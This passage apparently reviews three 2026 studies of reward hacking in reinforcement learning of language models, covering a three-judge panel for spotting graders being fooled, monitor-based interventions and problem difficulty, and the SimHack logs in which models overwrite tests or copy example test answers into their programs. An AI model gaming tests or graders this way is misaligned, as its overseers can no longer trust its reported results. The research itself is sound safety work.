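Studies like this depend on what they take as true performance. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three frontier models and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree that it is. The individual judges scored 79 to 81 for agreement with human graders, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Human graders agree with each other about as well. Because the panel applies the same rubric as the training grader, it can detect a model that fools the grader but not one that exploits a bad rubric. Requiring all three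 judges to agree makes the panel stricter than a single grader, so some gap between the training grader's scores and the panel's would exist even without hacking. A widening gap is therefore better evidence of hacking than a large one.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that when tests supplied the reward, models trained on easier coding problems hacked less and kept more of their performance gains. Doubling the training from 400 steps to 800, to check whether the hacking was only delayed, didn't significantly change the rate of hacking or performance on the test problems. Performance could still have peaked before step 400, since the comparison covers only the second half of training. The calculation for pass/fail rewards would predict the benefit of easier problems, because a model that can often solve a problem honestly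 starts with a higher ratio of honest passes to false ones.

*SimHack* (2026) provides more detailed records of such runs, logging the training of language models step by step on coding problems with known loopholes. A model can overwrite the tests in one set of 992 problems, and in another set of 950 it can see the example tests and write their answers into its program. The logs cover 31 settings of the first loophole, including different learning rates and KL penalties, and 20 runs with the second. The researchers plan to release the data, which could help show how often the number of honest solutions falls as hacking spreads.
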